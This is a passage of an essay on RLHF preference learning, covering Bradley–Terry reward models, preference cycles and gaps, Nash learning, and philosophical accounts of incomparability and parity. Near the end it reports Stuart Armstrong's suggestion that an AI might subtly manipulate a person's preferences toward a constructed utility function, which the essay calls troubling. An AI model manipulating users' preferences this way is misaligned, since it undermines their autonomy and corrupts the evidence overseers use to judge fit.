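2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that fits the annotators' choices.
3. They train the language model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

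The second step normally uses the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the chance that an annotator picks y over another answer z is

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

An option has a 50% chance of being chosen over another with an equal score, a 73% chance if it leads by one point, and an 88% chance if it leads by two. Because these probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

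The first step assumes completeness if the annotator has to pick an answer. The second assumes completeness and transitivity, because scores are numbers and numbers can always be ranked. It also makes a stronger assumption about how often annotators pick one answer over another. Suppose they pick A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, which are odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. The formula multiplies these odds, so they must pick A over C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If they do so only 70% of the time, their majority choices are still transitive, but no scores fit them exactly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that the logarithms of the odds must add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains the restriction by counting. Ten answers form 45 pairs, each with its own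 probability, but the model has only nine free numbers to fit them.

Even a perfect fit doesn't show that the annotators had a complete ranking. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the model fits exactly whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt are generated independently of each other. A developer can arrange this by having one system write good answers and another write bad ones. The model can also fit perfectly when annotators favour familiar formats or short answers without thinking. The scores then reflect that habit, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that they can reverse the ranking the annotators would give on reflection.

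### What the scores do with a cycle

Suppose a large group of annotators compares three answers, A, B and C, judging every pair equally often. The best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B.

| Pair | Annotators' choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 63% |
| B over C | 60% | 43% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

The majority choices form a cycle, but the scores rank A first, then C, then B, which reverses two of the three majorities. In the third step, developers would train the language model towards A, although annotators usually picked C over A.

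At the best fit, the model's predicted number of wins for each answer equals the answer's actual number. For example, A won 80% of its comparisons with B and 40% of those with C, and the model predicts 63% and 57%, which add up to the same total. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by total wins. Ranking by total wins is the Borda count, the same rule as ranking the three lunch restaurants by average win rate.

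The link between the Bradley–Terry model and the Borda count is older than RLHF, but *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) extended it to "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the annotator is, what she was asked to look for or what day it is. The paper proved that the fitted scores still order the options by Borda count, provided that developers pick the pairs uniformly at random, have unlimited data and put no restrictions on the scores.

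Real datasets rarely meet the first condition. Pukdee and colleagues later proved that, without it, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the annotators' choices, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the annotators compared C with A five times as often as the other pairs, and chose in the same proportions as before, the ranking would change from A-C-B to C-A-B. By choosing which comparisons to collect, the designer can therefore affect which preferences in a cycle the ranking overrides.

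The scores can contradict a majority even without a cycle. If annotators pick A over both B and C 55% of the time, and B over C 95% of the time, a majority prefers A to each of the others. But B gets the higher score because its average win rate is 70% and A's is 55%. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that such conflicts can't occur under a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that an answer that beats another at least half the time also does at least as well as it against every third answer. The example fails this condition because A beats B but does much worse than B against C.

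### What the scores do with a gap

Forced choices affect the scores differently when the annotator can't rank the options. Suppose the woman who has a gap between law and philosophy has to choose anyway. She picks philosophy over law half the time, and still does so half the time when the law job pays $1,000 more. Between the two law jobs, she picks the better-paid one 95% of the time.

With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model puts philosophy between the two law jobs. It fills the two gaps in her preferences by predicting that she will pick the better-paid law job over philosophy 66% of the time, and philosophy over the other law job 66% of the time. It also weakens her only preference, for the extra money, from 95% to 79%.

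In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove that forced choices can also make a rational person look error-prone. They assume that she has two utility functions. When these rank the options differently and she is forced to choose, she combines them using weights that vary slightly from one occasion to the next.

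Of the two jobs, A scores 80 on income and 20 on free time, and B scores 30 and 70. A is 50 points ahead on income and 50 behind on free time, so the woman picks A whenever the weight on income is above one half. If that weight averages 0.55 and typically varies by 0.1, she picks A about 69% of the time. A learner that assumes a single utility function will infer that she prefers A and that she picks B by mistake the other 31% of the time. If she compares A with a version that is five points better on both scores, she picks the better version whatever the weights are. Her apparent mistakes are therefore more common when the two utility functions conflict.

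The mistake matters when an AI system has to decide whether to consult her. Benavoli and colleagues study a robot that can carry out its own suggestion, do nothing or let the person decide. Letting her decide is always optimal if she is rational and the robot is uncertain about her utility function. It is never optimal if she seems to make mistakes and the robot relies on a single exact estimate of her utility function, because by that estimate her mistakes can only make the outcome worse. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences to learn from, a robot with such an estimate never consulted the person. When a rational person could answer that two options are incomparable, consulting her was never worse than the alternatives.

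The proof depends on her weights varying. If she settled every forced choice with the same weights, she would look consistent, and the robot would learn an exchange rate between income and free time that she used only because she had to answer. The paper notes that other ways of choosing between incomparable options also produce apparent mistakes, and its remedy for the robot's overconfidence doesn't depend on any of them. A robot that keeps track of its uncertainty may consult her even if it wrongly believes she makes mistakes.

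### Whether an optimiser can tell a gap from a tie

Wang argues that the problem lies in the design of AI agents as well as in the data. An agent designed as an optimiser looks for the best option, and Wang claims that it can't distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. He calls this the identification problem.

The claim is clearly right for agents that merge several objectives into a weighted sum, because a single total can't represent a gap. Other agents keep the objectives apart and discard only the options that are worse than another on every count. Jobs A and B both survive this test whether the woman has a gap in her preferences between them, is indifferent, or cares so much about free time that she clearly prefers B.

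But a method with several objectives can do more than produce this list. Wang's own proposal, the group of reward functions with slightly different weights, can distinguish ties from gaps. Two options are tied if all the functions give them equal totals, and there is a gap if the functions disagree about which is better. An ordinary optimiser could use each function as its objective, so the obstacle is the habit of merging or discarding the objectives. Wang accepts that the problem may be solvable.

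The agent also needs data that distinguish gaps from ties. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two utility functions who could keep both options when the functions disagreed, and their method recovered both functions from 100 choices. However, they assumed that no two options had equal utility, so there were no ties to distinguish from gaps. Drago and colleagues' format records the difference by offering separate answers for "indifferent" and "incomparable".

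Wang argues that language models aren't a counterexample, even though they readily describe choices as hard. A language model asked to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, he says, predicts what a person in that position might write rather than weighing the holidays. He adds that studies of how language models make decisions generally assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent. The uncertainty in a model's predictions can't identify a gap, because an even split between two answers could also come from a tie or missing information.

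This reply is a reason not to take the words at face value, but it doesn't show that a language model can't sort the cases correctly. Someone could check by running the small-improvement test on the model, using many pairs of options whose status people have already judged. Wang thinks training a model to recognise gaps is possible in theory but impractical, because ordinary people can't reliably separate incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment gives some reason to doubt that people are this unreliable, since their subjects almost never said they couldn't rank a gamble against itself. Those were simple money gambles, though, and separating a gap from missing information is harder than separating it from a tie.

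If annotators like answers that acknowledge a dilemma, the reward model will give such answers high scores whether or not the options are incomparable. A language model trained with RLHF may then produce the words "this is a hard choice" as a learned style of answering.

### How often feedback contains cycles

Papers on new preference models often begin by stating that human preferences are cyclic, and usually cite Tversky's lotteries. But nobody appears to have directly counted the cycles in annotators' comparisons of language model answers. To find a cycle within one person's preferences, researchers need her to compare at least three answers to the same prompt in separate pairs, preferably more than once. If she ranks the answers in a list or gives each one a score, no cycle can appear.

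The closest evidence does not measure gaps or cycles directly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people scored answers to ordinary and safety-related questions. It finds that the typical annotator is routinely inconsistent across similar prompts, so a few careless people can't explain the inconsistency. But someone who rates similar answers differently on two occasions may have a ranking that changes, rather than a cyclic one.

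*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looks for failures of transitivity in two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. But the judges were LLaMA3 models, so the results concern those models' judgements rather than people's preferences.

A third kind of evidence comes from cycles that researchers built themselves. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) took triples of answers from UltraFeedback and changed the criterion from pair to pair. For instance, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness and C beat A on honesty again. The four resulting test sets have 216 to 363 cases each. They can show whether a model can store a cycle, but there may be no person who held all three preferences at once.

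Some developers also remove cycles before anyone can count them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers compare annotations with a reward model that they check against human-verified examples. If comparisons in a cycle contradict this model, they correct them or give them less weight. The reward model is a Bradley–Terry model, which always produces a transitive ranking, so the links that disagree with that ranking count as errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the model as a smooth approximation to partly intransitive preferences, and notes that the cleaned data could also train models that allow cycles.

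#### Cycles from pooling annotators

Pooled comparisons can form a cycle even if every annotator has a consistent ranking. This happens because rankings differ between annotators, just as the academic's ranking of meeting places differed from day to day.

Different kinds of annotator groups can produce the same pairwise data. If half of the annotators rank the answers A-B-C and the other half C-B-A, every pair splits 50-50. The pairs would also split 50-50 if every annotator were indifferent, or had a gap on every pair and tossed a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify the different types of annotator in a mixed group, and that researchers need rankings of three or more answers. In this example, such rankings would reveal the two groups.

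Unlike breaking a cycle within one person's preferences, breaking a pooled cycle leaves each annotator's ranking intact, but it decides whose ranking has more influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this problem with a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. If 80% of users gain one unit of utility from leaving the grant out and 20% lose ten, leaving it out lowers average utility by 1.2 units. But the comparisons record only which answer each user prefers, not how strongly, so the fitted scores favour leaving it out.

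Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tried this on data that combined comparisons judged for helpfulness with comparisons judged for harmlessness. Wide ranges showed where the two aims conflicted, which a single score hides. Choosing cautiously within those ranges also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The designer still has to choose how cautious to be.

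### Models that can keep a cycle

To represent a cycle, a reward model has to score pairs of answers instead of single ones. The general preference model from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* does this, in its simplest version, by placing each answer on a circle and scoring one answer against another by the sine of the angle between them. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around the circle, each score is sin 120°, or about 0.87. When this score replaces the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70% of the time. Larger versions use several circles and weight them according to the prompt.

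Like the functions that economists use for cyclic preferences, the model makes room for cycles but not for gaps.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this design cannot always represent an answer that beats every answer in a cycle. On a single circle, an answer beats only those in the half-circle to one side of it. Three evenly spaced answers never fit in one half, so a fourth answer cannot beat all three. More circles solve this case, but the paper proves that for any fixed number of circles, there is a cycle for which no position beats every answer in it.

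Their solution is to give each answer both an ordinary score and a position. The score of y against z is then

r(y) − r(z) + c(y, z),

where c is the cyclic part. Statisticians have used the same kind of split, and *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) explains that it is unique when every pair has been compared. In the example with 80%, 60% and 60%, the logarithms of the odds are 1.39, 0.41 and 0.41, which add up to 2.20 around the cycle. Each link gets a third of this, 0.73, as its cyclic part. What remains is 0.65 for A over B, −0.33 for B over C and −0.33 for C over A, which a ranking of A, then C, then B explains exactly. More than half of the strength of A over B therefore comes from the cycle. The other two majorities exist only because of it.

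Huang and colleagues report that the split brought only a small gain in the most direct comparison, an improvement of 1.23% with a two-billion-parameter model on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The split model also did better on questions with several equally good answers. It learned faster and more accurately than the general preference model on data that mixed rankings and cycles, but the researchers had made those data themselves.

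In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain from the general preference model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, and measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred its answers to a fixed set of reference answers, adjusting for length because judges tend to favour long answers. Their method had an adjusted win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for a similar method with a Bradley–Terry reward model.

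The same experiments suggest that the gain did not come from keeping cycles. When the researchers replaced the Bradley–Terry model with the general preference model in two existing training methods, the length-adjusted win rate fell in all four comparisons, in one case from 42.6% to 39.5%. The unadjusted rate rose in all four, but so did the average answer length.

The new method also rescales each circle so that none can dominate, and it intervenes when training starts to improve one aspect of the answers at the expense of the rest. It averages each answer's scores against the other answers in its group. In a perfectly balanced cycle of three answers, each answer wins one comparison and loses the other by the same amount, so every average is zero. The language model then learns nothing from the cycle, which is also what would happen with a Bradley–Terry model that scored the three answers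 equally.

### The rule that selects an answer

A preference model that stores a cycle still doesn't determine which answer a chatbot should give. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, note that there may be no answer that beats all the others, so researchers usually aim for a Nash equilibrium instead. Munos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as Nash learning from human feedback. The language model learns a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. If there is no penalty for moving away from the original model, this mix is a maximal lottery.

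Koriyama and Liang (2026) argue in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that this goal is too pessimistic, because it requires preparing for an opponent who always picks the most damaging alternative. They propose a process that starts from one answer and repeatedly moves to another, with moves to preferred answers more likely. The chance of giving each answer is the share of time the process spends on it in the long run.

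The three answers from the earlier example show how much depends on the rule. Suppose the original language model gives each a third of the time. The middle three rows use the log odds and the same strength of pull towards the original model.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the answer with the highest score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score, with a pull towards the original model | 45% | 23% | 32% |
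| Nash learning, with the same pull | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| Koriyama and Liang's process | 39% | 25% | 36% |
| Nash learning on win rates, with no pull | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Every row uses the same annotators' choices, but A is the most likely answer in the first four rows and C in the last. With Nash learning, the most likely answer is A or C depending on how strongly the developers hold the language model to its original behaviour. They normally choose this setting for other reasons, such as to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. When they don't hold it to its original behaviour at all, replacing the win rates with the logarithms of the odds also changes the result, raising C's share from 60% to 63%.

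Koriyama and Liang prove that the middle three rules differ little when the cyclic part of the preferences is small. They also show that the first round of training under either alternative approximately reproduces ordinary RLHF with average scores, and that cycles affect the result only from the second round. Developers who stop after one round would therefore gain little from storing the cycle. Lee and colleagues prove that a learner can approach an equilibrium efficiently under many penalties for diverging from the original model, so efficiency alone doesn't determine which penalty to use.

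These methods avoid overruling a preference when they fit the model, but they leave the decision to the rule that selects an answer. That can still be an improvement, because developers can see the cycle, which a single score hides, and compare rules before choosing one. However, developers can't tell from the annotators' comparisons which rule to use, and the annotators don't choose it in any of these methods.

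When preferences have gaps, the robot can also remain undecided. In Benavoli and colleagues' version with several utility functions, it acts only if one option is better under its dominance rule. The robot adds no preference of its own, but someone else has to choose when it is undecided.

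## Whether a repair adds values the person did not hold

An assistant can fill gaps and break cycles in a person's preferences in many ways, and the method it uses can change what it recommends. Critics object that the assistant then acts on values the person never held, which is true of some repairs but not others. Whether it is true of a particular repair depends largely on what it means for someone's preferences to have a gap.

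### When a repair adds something

Suppose the woman choosing between law and philosophy would take philosophy if law paid less than $90,000 a year, and law if it paid more than $130,000. She has no preference if the salary is between those amounts. A firm offers her $110,000. One assistant completes her ranking by treating the careers as equally good when law pays $100,000, so it recommends law. Another uses $120,000 and recommends philosophy. Both completions keep every preference she has, but each depends on a number she never gave.

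We can therefore say that a repair adds a value when another repair, equally faithful to the person's preferences, would recommend something different. Many repairs add nothing in this sense. For example, if the firm offered $150,000, both assistants would recommend law. If she preferred a job in publishing to both careers, every completion would put publishing first. But when an assistant must choose between two options she can't rank, Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees that one completion ranks the first option higher and another ranks the second higher, so any recommendation goes beyond her recorded preferences.

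The test is harder to apply to cycles, because designers disagree about what makes a repair faithful. The ranking of the three lunch restaurants that conflicts with the fewest of the woman's 60 choices is Y-Z-X. If faithfulness means contradicting as few choices as possible, Y-Z-X is more faithful than any other ranking, and choosing it adds nothing. If faithfulness means giving up the preference she would pay least to keep, X-Y-Z may be more faithful. A designer who chooses Y-Z-X has then added the decision to count choices rather than money.

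Both salaries fit the woman's recorded preferences, but a fact about her may make one of them correct. Philosophers have four main accounts of what a gap in someone's preferences is, and the accounts differ on whether such a fact exists.

### What a gap might be

The woman may not know her own ranking. On this account, there is an exact salary, say $104,000, at which the careers are equally good for her. The assistant that uses $120,000 is mistaken, and a good completion reveals the ranking she already had. This would explain the result of the small-improvement test even if her preferences are complete. Similarly, a hiker who can't tell which of two distant hills is higher still can't tell after someone adds a metre to one, although both hills have definite heights.

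Wang, who describes this as a minority view, replies that Sartre's student could still find his choice hard even if he knew exactly how much he could contribute to the Free French and how much his mother would suffer. Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, imagines an all-knowing god comparing someone's future as a tax accountant with their future as a lumberjack. The god might find neither better, even if one were slightly improved. These examples are less decisive than they seem. An all-knowing god would know of any hidden ranking, so Chang's example assumes there is none.

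John Broome argues that the gap is vague. If neither career were better at any law salary between $90,000 and $130,000, then as the salary fell one dollar at a time, philosophy would become better at an exact dollar, which is hard to believe. If the edge of the range were blurred instead, then near $90,000 it would be unclear whether philosophy was better, but clear that law was not. Broome argues that this would be enough to make philosophy better, since it would have some claim to be better and law would have none. But that contradicts the assumption that it was unclear whether philosophy was better. He concludes that there is no range in which it is definitely true that neither career is better. Instead, at each salary in the gap, it is neither true nor false that law is better.

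On Broome's account, completing the ranking is like deciding exactly how many seats make a vehicle a bus. The assistants sharpen the woman's values at different points, and both are acceptable. Critics reject the step from "law is clearly not better" to "philosophy is better", because it is possible that neither is better. Chang adds that we may settle a vague case by stipulation or a coin toss, but we may not place a foster child by tossing a coin between two definitions of the child's best interests. A defender of vagueness can answer that some vague questions are also serious, such as when a patient counts as dead. Chang's objection therefore shows that some sharpenings need a justification, but it does not show that hard choices are never vague.

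Joseph Raz holds that some options are incomparable. He argues that the small-improvement test rules out a tie, and that refusing to compare some goods is part of valuing them. Someone who would name a price for a friendship doesn't value it as a friend would. An assistant that put any price on a friendship would therefore misdescribe a person who does value it that way. The main objection is that people deliberate about careers for months and think that some ways of deciding are better than others. If the careers can't be compared at all, it is unclear what this deliberation achieves. Raz answers that reasons can make both options worth choosing without determining which to choose, and that the person's will then decides between them.

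Chang's own account is parity. Two options are on a par if they are very different, each is better in some respects, and they are roughly as good as each other overall, like a painstaking essay and an original one that both deserve a B. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she argues that such options must be comparable. A miserable career in law is clearly worse than the philosophy career, so the two are comparable. Suppose the law career is improved in small steps, all of the same kind, until it becomes the one the firm is offering. It seems odd that one small improvement could make comparable careers incomparable, so the final pair should be comparable too. Since neither is better and they are not equally good, they must stand in a fourth relation. A critic can reply that the same reasoning seems to prove that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap.

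If the careers are incomparable or on a par, there is no unknown salary to discover and no vague boundary to make precise. An assistant that chooses $100,000 therefore commits the woman to a new view about how much money should count in her career. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose model Wang adopts, call options incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. On this milder description, each assistant gives her a preference she could reasonably have but did not hold before.

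More than one of these accounts can apply to the same gap. In a single decision, the woman may not know her own taste in office work, be vague about what counts as a decent income, and be torn between security and intellectual freedom.

### Why behaviour can't identify the errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that more data about a person's behaviour cannot by itself settle which preferences a repair should keep. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the actions observed, because one can choose a planner that produces them whatever the person wants.

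The woman chose restaurant Z over X 18 times out of 20. She may want Z and occasionally slip, want X and be very bad at getting it, or want neither and act from habit. All three explanations can fit this record, and the same kinds of explanation can fit every other choice she makes. Watching her longer would not help, because the result already assumes that the observer knows how she acts in every situation.

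Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person's wants and planner. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce her actions, so it can't be much shorter than a program that just lists what she does in each situation. Three absurd explanations are barely longer than that:

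- She wants nothing and acts as she does regardless.
- At each moment, she wants only to do whatever she is doing, and she does it.
- At each moment, she wants anything except what she is doing, and she always picks the worst action by her own standards.

A sensible explanation of a person's behavior, one that includes her real aims and biases, needs a longer program than an absurd one. Even if we exclude the absurd explanations, every sensible one has an opposite of similar length, in which she wants the reverse and her planner selects actions that defeat her wants. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether she is pursuing her aims or sabotaging them.

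If an AI system acts on the wrong explanation, the consequences could be severe. A system's regret is the difference between the reward it achieves and the most it could have achieved. Whatever the system does, its regret is at least half the largest regret possible under some reward function that is consistent with the person's behaviour.

The argument about simplicity is partly informal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to reasonable languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. But an assistant could hardly justify its reading of the woman by pointing to a language invented to favour that reading.

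To choose an explanation, a designer must make assumptions about people's aims or mistakes that no observation of behaviour can establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' test for real cycles relies on one, that stronger preferences produce faster choices. The person may already hold such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so people must already share many such assumptions. If the woman would also call her choice a slip, an assistant that corrects it is using her own standards, even though it could not have learned them from her choices alone.

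Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more general assumption, called resource rationality. It explains apparent errors as the result of using limited time, memory and attention sensibly, and gives more weight to choices people made after longer thought. If the woman chose X over Y in a hurry but made her other choices carefully, an assistant would have some reason to reverse the hurried one. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea, which explains biases as good solutions to the problems humans evolved to face. They doubted that anyone could carry it out, and objected that it treats people's goals as roughly those of evolution. That objection has less force against resource rationality, which doesn't take its goals from evolution. However, resource rationality only helps to identify mistakes. If someone has thought carefully and still has no exchange rate between income and intellectual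 freedom, it doesn't provide one.

### The search for a rational self

Economists often deal with inconsistent choices by asking what the person would choose if she made no errors. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that this method assumes each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that errors keep her choices from matching those preferences.

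A woman might book whichever restaurant is at the top of the screen. Even if she had perfect attention, unlimited memory and complete self-control, we couldn't work out whether she would book X or Y, because no rule of good reasoning favours either restaurant. She might also notice the effect of the screen and be content with it. If her preference really depends on the order, removing her errors doesn't uncover a preference independent of it. An assistant that ranks X above Y has to base that ranking on something other than the correction of her errors.

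*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about methods that try to clean up preferences. Preferences alone don't determine what counts as full information or which circumstances make a choice unrepresentative, so someone has to decide. Everyone would agree about an easy case, like Bernheim and Rangel's visitor who looks the wrong way and steps in front of a car. It is harder to say whether an assistant should trust the choices a woman makes when she is tired and wants comfort or those she makes in the morning when she wants to be healthy, because calling either set her real preferences takes a side in her conflict with herself.

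The same problem arises before any repair begins, because a designer could ask about infinitely many comparisons and must select a few. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, the designer wants to find out whether a person values integrity. The designer has to think of asking about conflicts between honesty and kindness, or about promises that have become hard to keep, and those questions already depend on an idea of what integrity is. Similarly, a career questionnaire that covers only salary and hours will produce a ranking based on those alone.

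### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from these difficulties that a general-purpose assistant shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all. In their view, people construct preferences from their values as the need arises. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which the person judges the options by each of her values, tries to weigh those values against one another, and then chooses. The weighing may leave some options unranked. An assistant that completes her ranking in advance replaces her weighing with its own calculation.

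An assistant with a completed ranking may act on it as well as give advice. If it ranks law as the better career, it has a reason to steer her towards law, for instance by finding her more legal internships. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that such systems could reliably promote one outcome over another before people had formed any preference between them. If millions of assistants used the same weights, they could shift a generation's choice of careers, although no individual had asked for this.

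Their alternative is to train assistants to meet standards for good assistance, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant would recognise that some choices are hard, help the person make an informed decision and stay neutral about which option is best. Wang objects that such standards can produce hard choices too. For example, an assistant may have to choose between being frank and being gentle with a grieving user, and its standards may not rank the two. The alternative therefore moves some gaps from the user's preferences to the assistant's standards. It is still an improvement when the question is which career a user should have, because the standard of neutrality requires the assistant to leave that decision to her.

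Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) that much of the field overlooks the difference between values and preferences. They examined 94 influential papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. If alignment means only satisfying preferences, it is hard even to state the worry that a repair adds values. Chang illustrates the difference with a narcissist who always puts himself first. We can correct his logic and factual beliefs until his preferences are perfectly consistent, and they will still be narcissistic. So a repair that adds no preference may still fail to serve anything we would call a human value.

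### What people's own rules can justify

Defenders of repair can reply that people want their preferences to be consistent. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects accepted the rule of transitivity and usually changed their choices when they saw that they had broken it. This is a good defence of breaking a cycle that came from a slip, because the person would make the correction herself. The defence is weaker if she really holds all three preferences. Her acceptance of transitivity then gives the assistant a reason to drop one of them, but no reason to drop any particular one.

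The reply supports filling gaps even less. None of the six rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment required people to rank every pair of options, so participants' acceptance of those rules is not evidence that they want complete preferences. Even if a woman wanted a complete ranking of careers, it would not follow that she wanted the one that balances them at $100,000.

Her views about how to settle conflicts among her preferences, which philosophers call meta-preferences, might also help. Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers who proved that behaviour is not enough to infer preferences, included meta-preferences in a research agenda, which he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). In this proposal, an AI system does most of the inferring about what a person wants, but humans supply the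 assumptions and the method for combining her preferences.

The system first looks for partial preferences in the person's mental models, such as her judgement that one imagined situation would be better than another. It then groups similar preferences, extends them to situations she hasn't considered and combines them using weights. Meta-preferences can change the weights. For example, if she regrets how much she cares about status, the system can give status less weight.

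Suppose she is choosing among the three jobs A, B and C, scored on income and free time, and tells the assistant that income should never count for more than free time. On the original scales, the weight on income can then be at most one half. This rules out A, which wins only if the weight is above 0.545, but leaves both B and C. Which jobs her instruction rules out also depends on how the designer scaled the scores.

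Meta-preferences can conflict too. Armstrong's example is a person who wants a simple moral system but also thinks that human values are complex and easily lost. If meta-preferences could apply to themselves, a wish for simplicity could reinforce itself and a wish for complexity could undermine itself, because both wishes are simple. To avoid such loops, Armstrong starts with a default method of combining preferences and lets meta-preferences modify it only in certain ways. The designer chooses the default, so the person's own views guide the repair but don't fully determine it.

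Armstrong largely accepts this. He describes constructing a person's utility function rather than learning it, and aims for an adequate result that would be safe under many different choices of method. This robustness is a useful test, because if every reasonable default leads to the same recommendation, the designer's choice among them has added nothing. But the test helps little with the choice between law and philosophy, where both outcomes are safe and different defaults would probably lead to different recommendations.

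Troublingly, Armstrong also suggests that if the constructed function is safe, designers might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it, since people tend to rebel when a machine tells them what they really want. The person's preferences would then match the function because the AI had changed them, so her later agreement would not be evidence that the function fit the preferences she started with.

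### Gaps that matter little

Often, nobody has reason to object to an added preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single reward function can be appropriate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning travel or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost, or comfort against time. If a shopping assistant picks one of two jams that a man can't rank, it adds a preference by our test, but he loses nothing he cares about and saves some time.

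This defence works whichever account of gaps is correct, because it doesn't deny that the assistant added something. But it requires the gap to be minor and isolated. A travel site that chose Lisbon for every undecided customer would make a trivial difference to each customer but a large one to hotels in Barcelona. The site could vary its recommendations at random without violating any customer's preferences. It also matters whether the assistant uses the added preference elsewhere. Choosing the cheaper jam today is harmless, but concluding that the man cares mostly about price could affect which doctor the assistant finds for him.

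### Handing the choice back

For serious gaps, the most natural reply is to let the person decide. Chang's Parity Framework is a design for AI systems that do this. Most systems can choose one option, choose the other, or toss a coin because the two are equally good. Her framework adds a fourth answer, that the choice is hard. When the system gives that answer, it returns the decision to a human and changes its later rankings to reflect the response.

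Her main example is a factory that uses an algorithm to find the best job candidate. Arun is very productive but a poor problem-solver and not much of a team player. Bing is less productive but creative and excellent in a team. The algorithm rates the two as on a par, so the hiring committee meets to discuss them and can respond in two ways.

The committee may commit to productivity, which means that its members back productivity as something the firm stands for. Chang believes that such a commitment can add value to an option, so Arun may now really be the better candidate for this firm. The algorithm then raises the importance of productivity just enough to put Arun ahead, while keeping its earlier rankings. Alternatively, the committee may drift, choosing Arun for good reasons without committing to productivity. The algorithm then records the choice but continues to treat similar cases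 as hard.

The same distinction could guide an assistant after the woman has taken the philosophy job. If she has committed to philosophy, she no longer has much reason to consider a slightly better offer from a law firm, and the assistant can stop looking for legal jobs. If she has drifted into it, the careers are still on a par, and she may want to hear about such offers. The assistant can't tell which happened from her choice alone, so it would have to ask her.

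This answers the objection about added values better than any automatic repair can. The decision still adds something to the woman's earlier preferences, but she is the one who adds it. Chang insists that the commitment must really happen. Even an algorithm that could perfectly predict a committee's commitment should not adjust its weights until the committee has made it. If the committee only pretends to commit to productivity, the algorithm might rank Charlie above Delicia because he is slightly more productive, although that choice is still hard by the committee's actual values. It might also report a hard choice between Ebo and Frances when Ebo is clearly better, because it gives too much weight to Frances's small advantage in productivity.

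The insistence on a real commitment depends on Chang's account of gaps. If the woman doesn't know her own ranking, she needs an accurate prediction of what she would conclude after more thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that assistants might aim at such informed preferences when a preference changes only because the person has learned something. If her preference is vague, no prediction could be more correct than another acceptable way of making it precise. Asking her is still useful on these accounts, since it can bring out information or let her choose how to make the preference precise. Chang notes that the mathematics of a system with a fourth answer could be useful even if her theory of parity is wrong.

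The committee's answer can also settle cases it never discussed, just as the woman's comparison of two jobs settled others. Once the algorithm has given productivity more weight, it will favour productive candidates in some later choices that it would otherwise have flagged as hard. This is right if the committee meant to endorse productivity in general, but not if it just liked Arun. So when the system hands a choice back to people, it should also show them what else their answer would decide.

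### Who decides which choices are hard

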